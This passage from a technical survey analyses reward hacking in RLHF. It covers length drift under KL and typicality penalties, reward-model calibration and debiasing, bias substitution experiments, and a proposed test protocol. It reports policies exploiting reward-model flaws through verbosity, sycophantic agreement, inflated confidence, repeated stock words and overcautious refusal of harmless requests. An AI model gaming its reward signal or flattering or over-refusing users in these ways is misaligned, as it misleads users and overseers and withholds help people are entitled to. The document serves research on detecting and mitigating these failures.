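In the second row, length belongs to V, so the penalty does not apply to it. Quality and length drift both rise by 73 per cent. N fixes the total amount of selection, so the squares of the three shifts add up to 3.04², or about 9.2, in every row. Once the oddity no longer influences the choice, quality and length share the selection that had gone to it.

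In the third row, length lies outside V, which is the case the theorem describes. The penalty then removes the length bias along with the oddity, and selection depends only on quality.

A test of quality alone would rightly count the second row as a success. But selection still reaches only 71 per cent of the attainable quality, and this share does not improve as N grows, so the shortfall no longer vanishes. A bias against length behaves the same way. If the weight on length were −1, the penalty would leave the selected answers 2.15 standard deviations shorter than average instead of 1.24.

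The second row assumes a penalty that cancels the oddity exactly. A penalty on distance cannot do this, because it subtracts a multiple of |O| whatever the sign of O. With λ = 2, responses with positive oddity lose the 2 · O they had gained, while those with negative oddity, already marked down by 2 · |O|, lose the same amount again. The selected response then effectively comes from the positive half, about 256 responses, and both quality and length rise by about 2.0. This is the same pattern as in the second row, with slightly smaller gains.

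Length drift can also fall while the length bias remains. Suppose long responses tend to be odd, as repetitive text often is. Selecting for oddity then indirectly selects for length, and cancelling the oddity removes that effect. In this example, the two effects balance when the correlation between length and oddity is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, cancelling the oddity reduces length drift from 2.61 to 2.15 standard deviations, although each standard deviation of length still adds one undeserved point. Shorter outputs after a penalty are therefore weak evidence that the bias is gone.

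### How far length drifts

The same kind of model gives the drift in tokens. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s². Suppose also that each extra token adds b undeserved points to the score, and that the rest of the score does not depend on length.

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a response with length ℓ by exp(bℓ/β), apart from factors unrelated to length. The logarithm of the new length distribution is, up to a constant,

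−(ℓ − μ)² / (2s²) + bℓ/β

This is again a normal distribution with variance s², but its peak has moved, so

length drift = b · s² / β

A squared Mahalanobis penalty subtracts λ(ℓ − μ)²/s² from the score instead. The adjusted score bℓ − λ(ℓ − μ)²/s² is highest at

length drift = b · s² / (2λ)

The first formula gives the mean of a distribution of outputs, and the second gives the length of the best-scoring response. They have the same form and agree when λ = β/2. The table uses b = 0.005, so 200 extra tokens add one point, and β = 0.1 (or λ = 0.05).

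| Spread of reference lengths (s) | Length drift | Drift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens | 180 tokens | 3 |
| 20 tokens | 20 tokens | 1 |

The score bias and the penalty coefficient are the same in both rows, but the drift is nine times as large in the first. Under either penalty, a policy that already writes answers of very different lengths is penalised less for lengthening them than one whose answers are uniform in length. Raising β or λ reduces the drift, but no finite value eliminates it.

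An unsquared distance, the form that IBL uses, instead subtracts a constant γ/s points per token in one dimension, where γ is the penalty's coefficient. Length does not drift if b is below γ/s, but if b is above it, each further token adds more reward than penalty, and length grows until some other limit stops it. The caution theorem requires λ to be at least ‖e‖ for the same reason.

The KL formula is a special case of a result by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that the change in the average of any bounded measure of behaviour, g, equals

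Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy and Z is the average of exp(r/β). (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) When optimisation is weak, this is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. For the normally distributed lengths above, that covariance is b · s², and the approximation is exact. For behaviours that a response either shows or does not, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference policy's rate. A policy that almost never shows a behaviour offers little to amplify.

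Shapira and colleagues tested the formula's predicted direction of change for sycophancy. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they scored 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Best-of-N with ordinary samples then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. This supports the predicted direction of change but not its predicted size, and the test covered agreement, not length.

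For best-of-N, the corresponding result is

length drift = M · b · s² / σᵣ

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the scores among responses to the same prompt. Cancelling an oddity lowers σᵣ, which is why length drift rose in the example. In reinforcement learning with a fixed β, σᵣ does not appear in the formula, so cancelling an independent oddity leaves length drift unchanged.

If a developer instead adjusts β to reach a fixed divergence K, the best-of-N pattern returns with √(2K) in place of M, and some of the divergence that the oddity had used goes to length. A defence may therefore affect length differently when β is left alone than when the divergence is fixed. The factor √(2K) also appears in a proof by Aouad and colleagues that, for normally distributed true rewards, no policy within divergence K can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations.

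### Three ways in which outputs inherit a bias

A bias survives most directly through the learned reward r̂, which every defence of the form r̂ − λα still contains. When two typical responses have equal penalties, r̂ alone determines which ranks higher, including its undeserved points for length. A larger λ reduces the influence of r̂, but it weakens the preference for quality by the same factor as the bias, so removing the bias requires changing r̂ itself.

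The second route is through the features, because a penalty can respond to a difference between two responses only if the features register it. If the features barely distinguish the two long answers to "17 + 26", one with the carried digit and one without, both look about equally typical, however wrong one of them is. In the linear model, this means replacing y with Ay, where the matrix A describes what the features record. The penalty does not respond to differences along any direction that A maps to zero.

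Features can also give a difference too much weight. If a reward model is trained on labels that favour length, its hidden states may change a lot with a response's length and only a little with its logic. An ordinary squared distance then mainly measures differences in length. A Mahalanobis distance corrects for such differences in scale, but it cannot recover information that the features lack.

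The third route is through the reference responses, and it exists even if the reward model is unbiased. Suppose a developer samples from a model whose answers average 150 tokens but builds the reference from a wordier model, with a mean of 250 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. With λ = 0.05, the squared penalty falls by

2 × 0.05 × 100 / 60² ≈ 0.0028 points

for each token added to a 150-token answer. The defence has created its own preference for length, more than half as strong as the bias of 0.005 in the previous example. A very large λ would pull the selected answers towards 250 tokens whatever the reward model had learned. Changing the reference responses would fix this, whereas correcting the reward model would not.

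These routes can also work against each other. A reference that gives unusually short answers may offset a score that favours long ones, as in the earlier table, where the penalty happened to equal the bias. The outputs would then have a reasonable average length, but the reward model would be as biased as before, and the two effects would no longer cancel out with a different reference.

### When length exploitation starts outside the data

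Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, present evidence for the more hopeful case. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy π defines an implicit reward,

β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

which is the score that π would be optimal for under a KL penalty. Park and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, on two datasets with slight length imbalances. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Without a length correction, the trained models' outputs were about twice as long on average as the answers in the data.

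Park and colleagues then plotted the implicit reward against length. On answers from the preference data, the correlation was weak or absent, but on the trained policies' own outputs, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in reward. They conclude that the exploitation of length is an out-of-distribution effect, in which the reward extrapolates wrongly to lengths the data did not cover.

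If they are right, a typicality penalty should help, possibly more than the drift formulas suggest. Suppose the score does not depend on length until a response is c tokens longer than the reference mean, and then rises by b points per token. Under the squared penalty, the best response is either at the mean or b · s²/(2λ) tokens above it. It is above the mean only if that distance is more than 2c. With b = 0.005, λ = 0.05 and s = 60, the distance is 180 tokens, so the penalty removes the exploitation if the error begins more than 90 tokens above the mean. If the error began at the mean, the drift would still be 180 tokens.

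The newer reward models' bias against verbosity may be another such case. It barely showed among ordinary samples, and a penalty that kept selection away from very long answers would rarely expose it.

One reason to doubt Park and colleagues' reading, however, is that the implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over the tokens of a response. When the policy itself generates the text, each token's average contribution is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer outputs can therefore accumulate more implicit reward even if the policy has no preference for length. For text from other sources, the average contribution can be negative, so part of the contrast between the two plots could come from this property of the formula. An ordinary reward model, which scores the whole response at once, would not share it.

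A weak correlation on typical responses can also be enough to cause a large drift. In the linear model, the drift under a KL penalty, measured in standard deviations of length, is

correlation between score and length × σᵣ / β

If length explains only 0.5 per cent of the variance in score, the correlation is 0.07. With σᵣ = 1 and β = 0.1, the drift is then 0.7 standard deviations. Lengths in the dialogue data had a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so the drift would be about 52 tokens, against an average length of about 80. This is probably too high, because the 74 includes differences between prompts and the formula uses the spread within a prompt. Even so, a correlation too weak to see in a scatter plot could account for a good part of the growth in length.

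Their experiments also show that restraining the policy more strongly is a costly way to control length, even if the cause lies outside the data. They added an explicit charge of α points per token to the objective, which in the linear model changes the drift to

(b − α) · s² / β

Unlike a larger β, the length penalty reduces length without weakening the incentive for quality. Policies trained with a small β and the length penalty produced outputs about as long as those from policies trained with β = 0.5 and no length penalty. The small-β policies had a higher KL divergence from the reference policy, but GPT-4, the judge, preferred their outputs more often, with win rates close to 20 per cent better on dialogue and 15 per cent better on summaries. Divergence was only weakly related to length, so limiting divergence was a poor way to limit length.

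### Limits of the linear model

In the linear model, as in Gao and colleagues' noise formula, plain best-of-N slows the rise in true quality but never makes it fall. The calculations above therefore show how a bias can persist, but they cannot reproduce the fall in accuracy that led Yu and colleagues to develop caution.

Performance may fall because the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error has light tails and is independent of true quality, quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. If the error has heavy tails, some policies obtain arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no better than it.

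When the error has heavy tails, choosing only responses that score above a rising threshold also returns average quality to its starting level, under suitable conditions, because nearly all the chosen responses owe their scores to the error. By the same reasoning, a light-tailed preference for length would barely affect which responses are chosen. Cancelling the heavy-tailed error would then increase both the quality gain and the length drift from near zero, a larger change than in the example.

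Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models, although one test was ambiguous. For the larger model, they also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have required about 13 nats (natural-log units) of KL divergence, for a gain of roughly 0.02 points. Aouad and colleagues derived a scaling law from a model of choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback, and it fitted their experiments closely. This further supports a normal model, but the evidence concerns the growth of overall reward, and we can infer little from it about length.

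Answer lengths are often far from normally distributed. In the dialogue data, preferred answers had a mean of 79.6 tokens, a median of 57 and a standard deviation of 74. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give about one answer in seven a negative length. The long right tail matters under a KL penalty because the bonus for length can grow faster than long answers become rare. If lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 80 tokens, for example, this would happen with b = 0.005 and β = 0.1, and the optimal policy would write until it reached the generation limit. The squared penalty prevents this because it eventually outgrows any constant bonus per token.

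The assumption that length is independent of quality is also doubtful, since longer answers often contain more useful material. If the correlation between them were 0.5, even a reward model that scored only quality would select answers 1.52 standard deviations longer than average at N = 512. Only drift beyond that amount could be attributed to a length bias.

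## Does correcting the reward model first solve the problem?

A typicality penalty can leave a length bias in place because it subtracts from a score that still contains the bias. The natural remedy is to correct the score first. Several methods do this, and their developers report shorter and better outputs. However, a correction that succeeds across a benchmark can still fail on individual prompts. Even a correction that works may lead training to exploit another flaw in the reward model.

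### Subtracting the score that length predicts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who proposed chi-squared selection.) They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward q and a bias b that depends only on the response's length ℓ in characters:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(ℓ)

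To estimate the bias, they fit a curve m(ℓ) of score against length over a large set of scored responses. The method is local regression. At each length, it fits a straight line to the responses of similar length, with more weight on the closest ones, and takes the line's value at that point. The corrected gap between two responses is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − [m(ℓ₁) − m(ℓ₂)]

Suppose a 400-character answer scores 5 and a 200-character answer scores 4, and the curve's values at those lengths are 3.5 and 2. The corrected gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the shorter answer now scores higher. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

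The subtraction is correct only if longer answers are no better on average, an assumption Huang and colleagues state. If longer answers contain more useful material, the curve includes some of that quality and the method removes it. Huang and colleagues therefore let users subtract only part of the curve. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work showing this risk in two other length corrections, which more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

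On the RewardBench benchmark, calibration cut the average absolute rank correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. The best version, which first subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

A training experiment by Huang and colleagues gives more direct evidence about outputs. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they scored five sampled answers, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The table shows the results for one of their two reward models. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge and adjusts its verdicts for length. The last column averages eight other benchmarks.

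| Language model | Scores used | Win rate (%) | Length (characters) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No DPO | 23.9 | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| | Original | 41.8 | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| | Fixed charge per character | 50.0 | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| | Calibrated | 51.4 | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No DPO | 47.0 | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| | Original | 62.8 | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| | Fixed charge per character | 67.5 | 1,491 | 60.5 |
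| | Calibrated | 69.5 | 1,798 | 60.8 |

Calibration stopped Llama's answers from getting longer and removed about two thirds of the increase in length for Gemma's. It also reduced how much DPO lowered scores on the other benchmarks. The fixed penalty on length did almost as well, so estimating the bias precisely added only a little to the benefit of discouraging length.

### Retraining the reward model to ignore length

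Two other methods change the reward model itself. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Kangwen Zhao and colleagues train two networks in turn. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score for a response from its length alone. The reward model then trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for any correlation between its scores and those predictions, which encourages it to predict the preference labels from features other than length.

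The small network's curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or, in some cases, dipped. A constant penalty per token would therefore overcorrect for length among long answers.

Correcting a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B lowered its accuracy from 80.7 to 73.6 per cent on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, and raised it from 56.9 to 65.7 per cent on pairs where it was shorter. Overall accuracy barely changed (70.1 to 69.8 per cent). A model that stops using length as a cue should show this pattern. The average length of best-of-8 selections fell from 148 tokens to 125, and their length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3 to 72.6 per cent.

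Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define an unbiased reward model causally, as one whose score would stay the same if only a response's length changed. Testing this directly would require the same answer at several lengths, which is hard to obtain. They therefore enforce a weaker condition that follows from the definition, that the reward model's outputs have the same distribution at every length. During training, they sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty for differences between the bins. A "conditional" version compares preferred responses only with preferred ones, and rejected only with rejected.

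Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on sycophancy by planting a bias. In 80 per cent of the training pairs, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The basic version of their method lowered this to 62.6 per cent and the conditional version to 19.8 per cent. For length, they show plots in which their policies won more often than policies trained with a plain length penalty.

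The method can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, the conditional version weakened an association between positive sentiment and mentions of music, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74.0 to 55.7 per cent.

Calibration, bias fitting and the causal method all measure the effect of length across responses to many prompts, but best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt.

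### Why the overall correlation can mislead

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a factual question and two essays, and length makes no difference within either pair.

| Response | Words | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer, short | 50 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Factual answer, long | 150 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Essay, short | 350 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Essay, long | 450 | 4 | 2.2 |

The pooled correlation between length and score, computed over all four responses, is 0.95, because the essays are longer and score higher. A straight line through the four points rises by 0.9 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line reduces the pooled correlation to exactly zero but creates a bias against length within each prompt, where there was none before. The shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.9 points higher than the longer one.

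Preference training gives no reason to trust the difference between the two prompts' scores. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 points to every essay's score would not change the loss. A correction that relies on such differences may be fitting an arbitrary offset left by training.

In the best-of-64 test mentioned earlier, calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval but not the correlation within prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues, reports the following average within-prompt correlations from that test for each of the five reward models.

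| Reward model | AlpacaEval: before | after | GSM8K: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

After calibration, the correlation was further from zero in seven of the ten cases. Most of the models then favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and all five favoured longer ones on GSM8K. The example above can explain both results. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers may tend to get high scores, so calibration penalises length. On GSM8K, hard problems may get long answers and low scores, so the fitted line slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length.

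The harm to quality was mostly small. Calibrated selections won between 48.2 and 51.2 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons with uncorrected ones. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1 to 61.2 per cent, mainly because accuracy with AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues used the same standard setting for every reward model, and tuning it might have helped.

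These results are consistent with the gains in the DPO experiment, which also compared answers to the same prompt. Both reward models in that experiment had a strong length bias, as DeBERTa does, and calibration improved DeBERTa's correlations on both benchmarks. Calibration seems to help when the bias within prompts is large, and to hurt when the pooled correlation comes mostly from differences between prompts.

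Lamparth and colleagues recommend removing each prompt's average before applying such corrections. In the example, this would leave no slope to subtract. They did not test calibration in that form, but removing a length direction built from long and short answers to the same prompt brought the AlpacaEval correlations closer to zero for all five models.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

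Lamparth and colleagues also studied what happens to other behaviour when training discourages length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, and the training score was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

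They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value and 600 training steps per run. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions with free-form answers. For TriviaQA, each policy also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
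| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The changes in sycophancy, shown in the last row, are not statistically significant.

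At λ = 8, answers were shorter and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, but the policy was wrong more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. The runs with λ = 0 did not have this damage, so the length penalty caused it. The effect varied a lot between seeds. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 at λ = 0.

Lamparth and colleagues treat this as bias substitution, in which suppressing one bias shifts optimisation to another without increasing true reward. They argue that reward models favour confident wording and that a length penalty removes hedges, so the policy's answers score higher by sounding sure. They did not measure whether the policy's scores came to depend more on confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by 0.04. A preference for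 confident wording doesn't by itself explain why more answers were wrong.

The size of the penalty matters too. Without it, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer. At λ = 4, answers were slightly shorter than before training, and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error. Clear damage appeared only at λ = 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues think four seeds were too few to detect the harm at λ = 4. Still, the experiment is better evidence against a heavy length penalty than against one that only cancels the bias.

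### How one correction moves other behaviour

The result of Shapira and colleagues in the previous section shows how a length correction affects other behaviour. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, subtracting c points per token from the score changes the average of any other measure g by approximately

−c · Cov(g, ℓ) / β

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. If short answers tend to sound more confident, the covariance is negative and the correction raises confidence. If long answers tend to be more accurate, the correction lowers accuracy. Neither change requires the reward model to favour confidence, so the GRPO results could arise without the mechanism that Lamparth and colleagues propose.

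In the earlier example, a length bias lengthened answers by three standard deviations. If confidence and length have a correlation of −0.3, the bias also lowered confidence by 0.9 standard deviations, so cancelling it raises confidence by the same amount.

Sycophancy might respond in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were at fault. They included only posts where Reddit users had decided that the poster was at fault. Responses that an AI judge classified as endorsing the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95 per cent interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty would therefore favour endorsement.

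The evidence is only correlational, and it depends on the measure. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the poster, that verdict was not reliably linked to response length. Sycophancy did not rise significantly in the GRPO runs either, but the test there was whether a policy abandoned correct facts under pressure, which is a different behaviour from siding with someone in a quarrel.

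### Retraining on the behaviours that training exploited

A developer could try to correct every flaw that the policy finds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty. A second language model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. Dynalize drops a penalty once it stops detecting the behaviour.

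A Qwen model was trained for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing, with an external benchmark for each as the measure of true quality.

| Training | Counselling: peak | end | Writing: peak | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without Dynalize, the reward-model score kept rising while quality fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 per cent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits are a problem only when repeated across many responses.

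Baldo and colleagues then tested whether they could fix the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of the behaviours on the list and the preferred reply showed none. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.6 per cent, almost the same as the original model's 78.5 per cent.

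A policy trained against the new reward model still hacked it. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, and the behaviours Dynalize found this time were mostly different. This comes closer to demonstrating bias substitution than the GRPO experiment did, because the correction targeted the reward model's preferences and the policy then exploited others. However, the result covers only one round of retraining on one task, and the new pairs may have preserved some old flaws because Baldo and colleagues required each preferred reply to score in the top quarter under the original reward model.

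### Would a typicality penalty catch the substitute?

A penalty can restrain a substitute behaviour only if that behaviour is unusual under the reference distribution and the features capture it. The penalty would probably not restrain the rise in stated confidence, because 84 per cent is not unusual for a model that averages 81. A wrong answer to a trivia question may not look unusual either.

Some substitutes are easier to notice. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a policy trained with a length penalty still deteriorated, this time by overcautiously refusing harmless requests. Miao and colleagues also found such refusals among the signs of hacking. In their experiments, hacked responses lay far from the fine-tuned model's normal ones, so a distance penalty should limit that kind of substitution.

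The habits in the Dynalize experiment are harder to classify. Hardly any replies began with "Okay" before training, but one word may barely change the features. A story containing "galactic" could be ordinary science fiction. A penalty that scores each response separately cannot detect that nearly every story has the same theme, whereas a KL penalty increases with such a change in frequency.

Beigi and colleagues, whose work Lamparth and colleagues also cite, report a more encouraging result. They found that sycophantic and verbose exploits occupy almost the same region of a reward model's features, and that a detector trained on either kind also recognised the other. One penalty could restrain both if that region lies outside the reference distribution, but it would miss both if ordinary responses already fall within the region.

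### Correcting the score and penalising atypical responses

The two remedies address different errors, so they should work better together. The three-feature model from the previous section, in which the learned reward is quality plus length plus twice an oddity, illustrates the possible gain. The table shows the average shifts, in standard deviations, for best-of-N with N = 512.

| Defence | Quality | Length | Oddity |
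|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.48 |
| Length correction only | 1.36 | 0 | 2.72 |
| Ideal typicality penalty only | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Both | 3.04 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting length alone raises quality by only about 10 per cent here, because the larger error remains and selection for oddity grows by the same proportion. Only the two remedies together make quality the sole basis for selection. This assumes that both remedies work perfectly and that the three features are independent.

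An imperfect correction would leave some bias for the penalty to restrain. Suppose a correction removes 90 per cent of the earlier bias of 0.005 points per token. With a squared penalty of λ = 0.05 and reference lengths that vary by 60 tokens, the drift falls from 180 tokens to 18. But if the developer also removed length from the features that the penalty uses, nothing would restrain the remaining bias. It may therefore be better to remove length from the score but keep it in the penalty, provided the reference answers have suitable lengths.

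A correction that reverses the bias is more dangerous. On AlpacaEval, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a stronger bias towards short answers after calibration than it had towards long ones before. If those short answers are typical, adding a typicality penalty could strengthen the effect of the new bias.

A search found no published experiment that combines a length-corrected score, or length-corrected features, with a typicality penalty. Yu and colleagues compare the reward model alone, the penalty alone and the two together, but only with uncorrected scores. Miao and colleagues pair a distance penalty with compressed features, but the compression keeps information about length if the labels favour it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, come close by combining debiasing with uncertainty estimates. Their reward model builds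 each score from a small number of non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress spurious cues such as length. However, the debiasing and the uncertainty estimates are both part of the reward model, and neither penalises departures from a reference distribution.

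## Which tests tell mitigation from preservation?

Developers often check a bias correction by scoring a fixed set of responses before and after it, then comparing accuracy or the correlation between score and length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution. They prove that no such check can establish that a correction worked, because optimisation produces different responses from those in the set.

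### Six outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing mean true reward, and spurious features other than the targeted one, in the outputs of optimisation with and without the correction. A feature is spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
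|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO runs with the heaviest length penalty count as harmful substitution because stated confidence rose while trivia accuracy fell. A correction can also be classified differently when developers estimate it from a different audit set, such as one labelled by AI judges instead of people.

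This scheme also needs a test of the reward model's bias itself before it can answer questions about typicality penalties. Such a penalty targets unusualness, so length is one of the "other" features. If accuracy rises and outputs get longer, the result is a contaminated success. If accuracy rises and length drift is unchanged, the result counts as successful mitigation, even though the reward model's length bias is intact.

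### Four outcomes with identical audit scores

The proof uses an example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality contributes to the true reward, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. A correction removes length from the score. In the audit set, the three features are independent normal variables. The proof varies only the language model, and the three features can be correlated in its responses.

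With β = 1, the covariance rule given earlier implies that removing length lowers mean confidence and mean quality, each by the correlation of that trait with length. If that correlation is negative, the mean rises.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
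| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any statistic computed on the audit set has the same value in all four rows, even one that uses the true reward. Such statistics include the headline accuracy of RewardBench and RewardBench2, and the style-controlled accuracy of RM-Bench. Adding more prompts or features to a benchmark doesn't help distinguish mitigation from preservation if its responses stay fixed.

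The labelling scheme also counts any change in another spurious feature, whatever its direction. In the example's two middle rows, optimisation raised confidence by 1.5 standard deviations before the correction and by only 1.0 afterwards. The scheme counts this change even though the correction reduced the exploitation of confidence. Reports of such changes should therefore give their sign.

Real benchmarks are more informative than this worst case. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and outcome quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Benchmark accuracy helps predict the outcome, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different results.

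The proof also depends on a mismatch between the audit set and the language model. If the audit responses come from the language model that the developer will optimise, the developer can reweight them by the exponential of the score to estimate the result of optimisation. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the sample barely contains. Estimating the result of best-of-N is even easier, because a developer can store a large pool of samples and apply any selection rule to it.

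### Measuring the optimised outputs

A companion theorem shows that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they measure the true reward and every listed spurious feature on the optimised outputs, with and without the correction. The proof is short because the classes are defined by exactly these quantities. The theorem is useful for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't make the true reward any easier to obtain. It also covers only the listed features, so a result can show no change in confidence, sycophancy and formatting even though an unlisted feature changed.

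The mean can also stay the same when the distribution changes. For example, if a defence replaced medium-length answers with equal numbers of very short and very long ones, mean length might not change.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on mitigating bias in preference learning and found that none supplied the evidence needed to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. Twelve reported that optimised outputs improved but did not track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 either did not measure the correction's effect on the true reward of optimised outputs or did not isolate that effect from other changes.

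Three of the twelve recorded response length. One of those three also recorded refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common with the corrected reward model at every N. None of the 30 measured confidence on optimised outputs. The survey did not cover caution or InfoRM. Caution would not have met the standard, because Yu and colleagues report only accuracy.

### A pool of answers and a grid of penalties

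No published protocol seems to apply these requirements to typicality penalties. The following tests are a proposed protocol, and those with a named source borrow from published methods. Caution on GSM8K would be a good first subject because a program can check the answers.

The researcher samples 512 answers to each question once, and records each answer's length, correctness, format, reward-model score r and prediction error α. The researcher can then test every combination of N and the mixing weight λ on the same pool without generating more text. A reasonable grid would run from N = 1 to 512 and use λ values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At λ = 1 only the penalty counts, so those results show which lengths it favours.

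The basic measurements for each cell of the grid are accuracy and length drift. Some drift may be legitimate, because correct answers may be longer or shorter than incorrect ones. To estimate the legitimate drift, the researcher can pick a correct answer at random for each question that has one and compare its length with the average for that question's pool. Only drift beyond this amount is a sign of bias.

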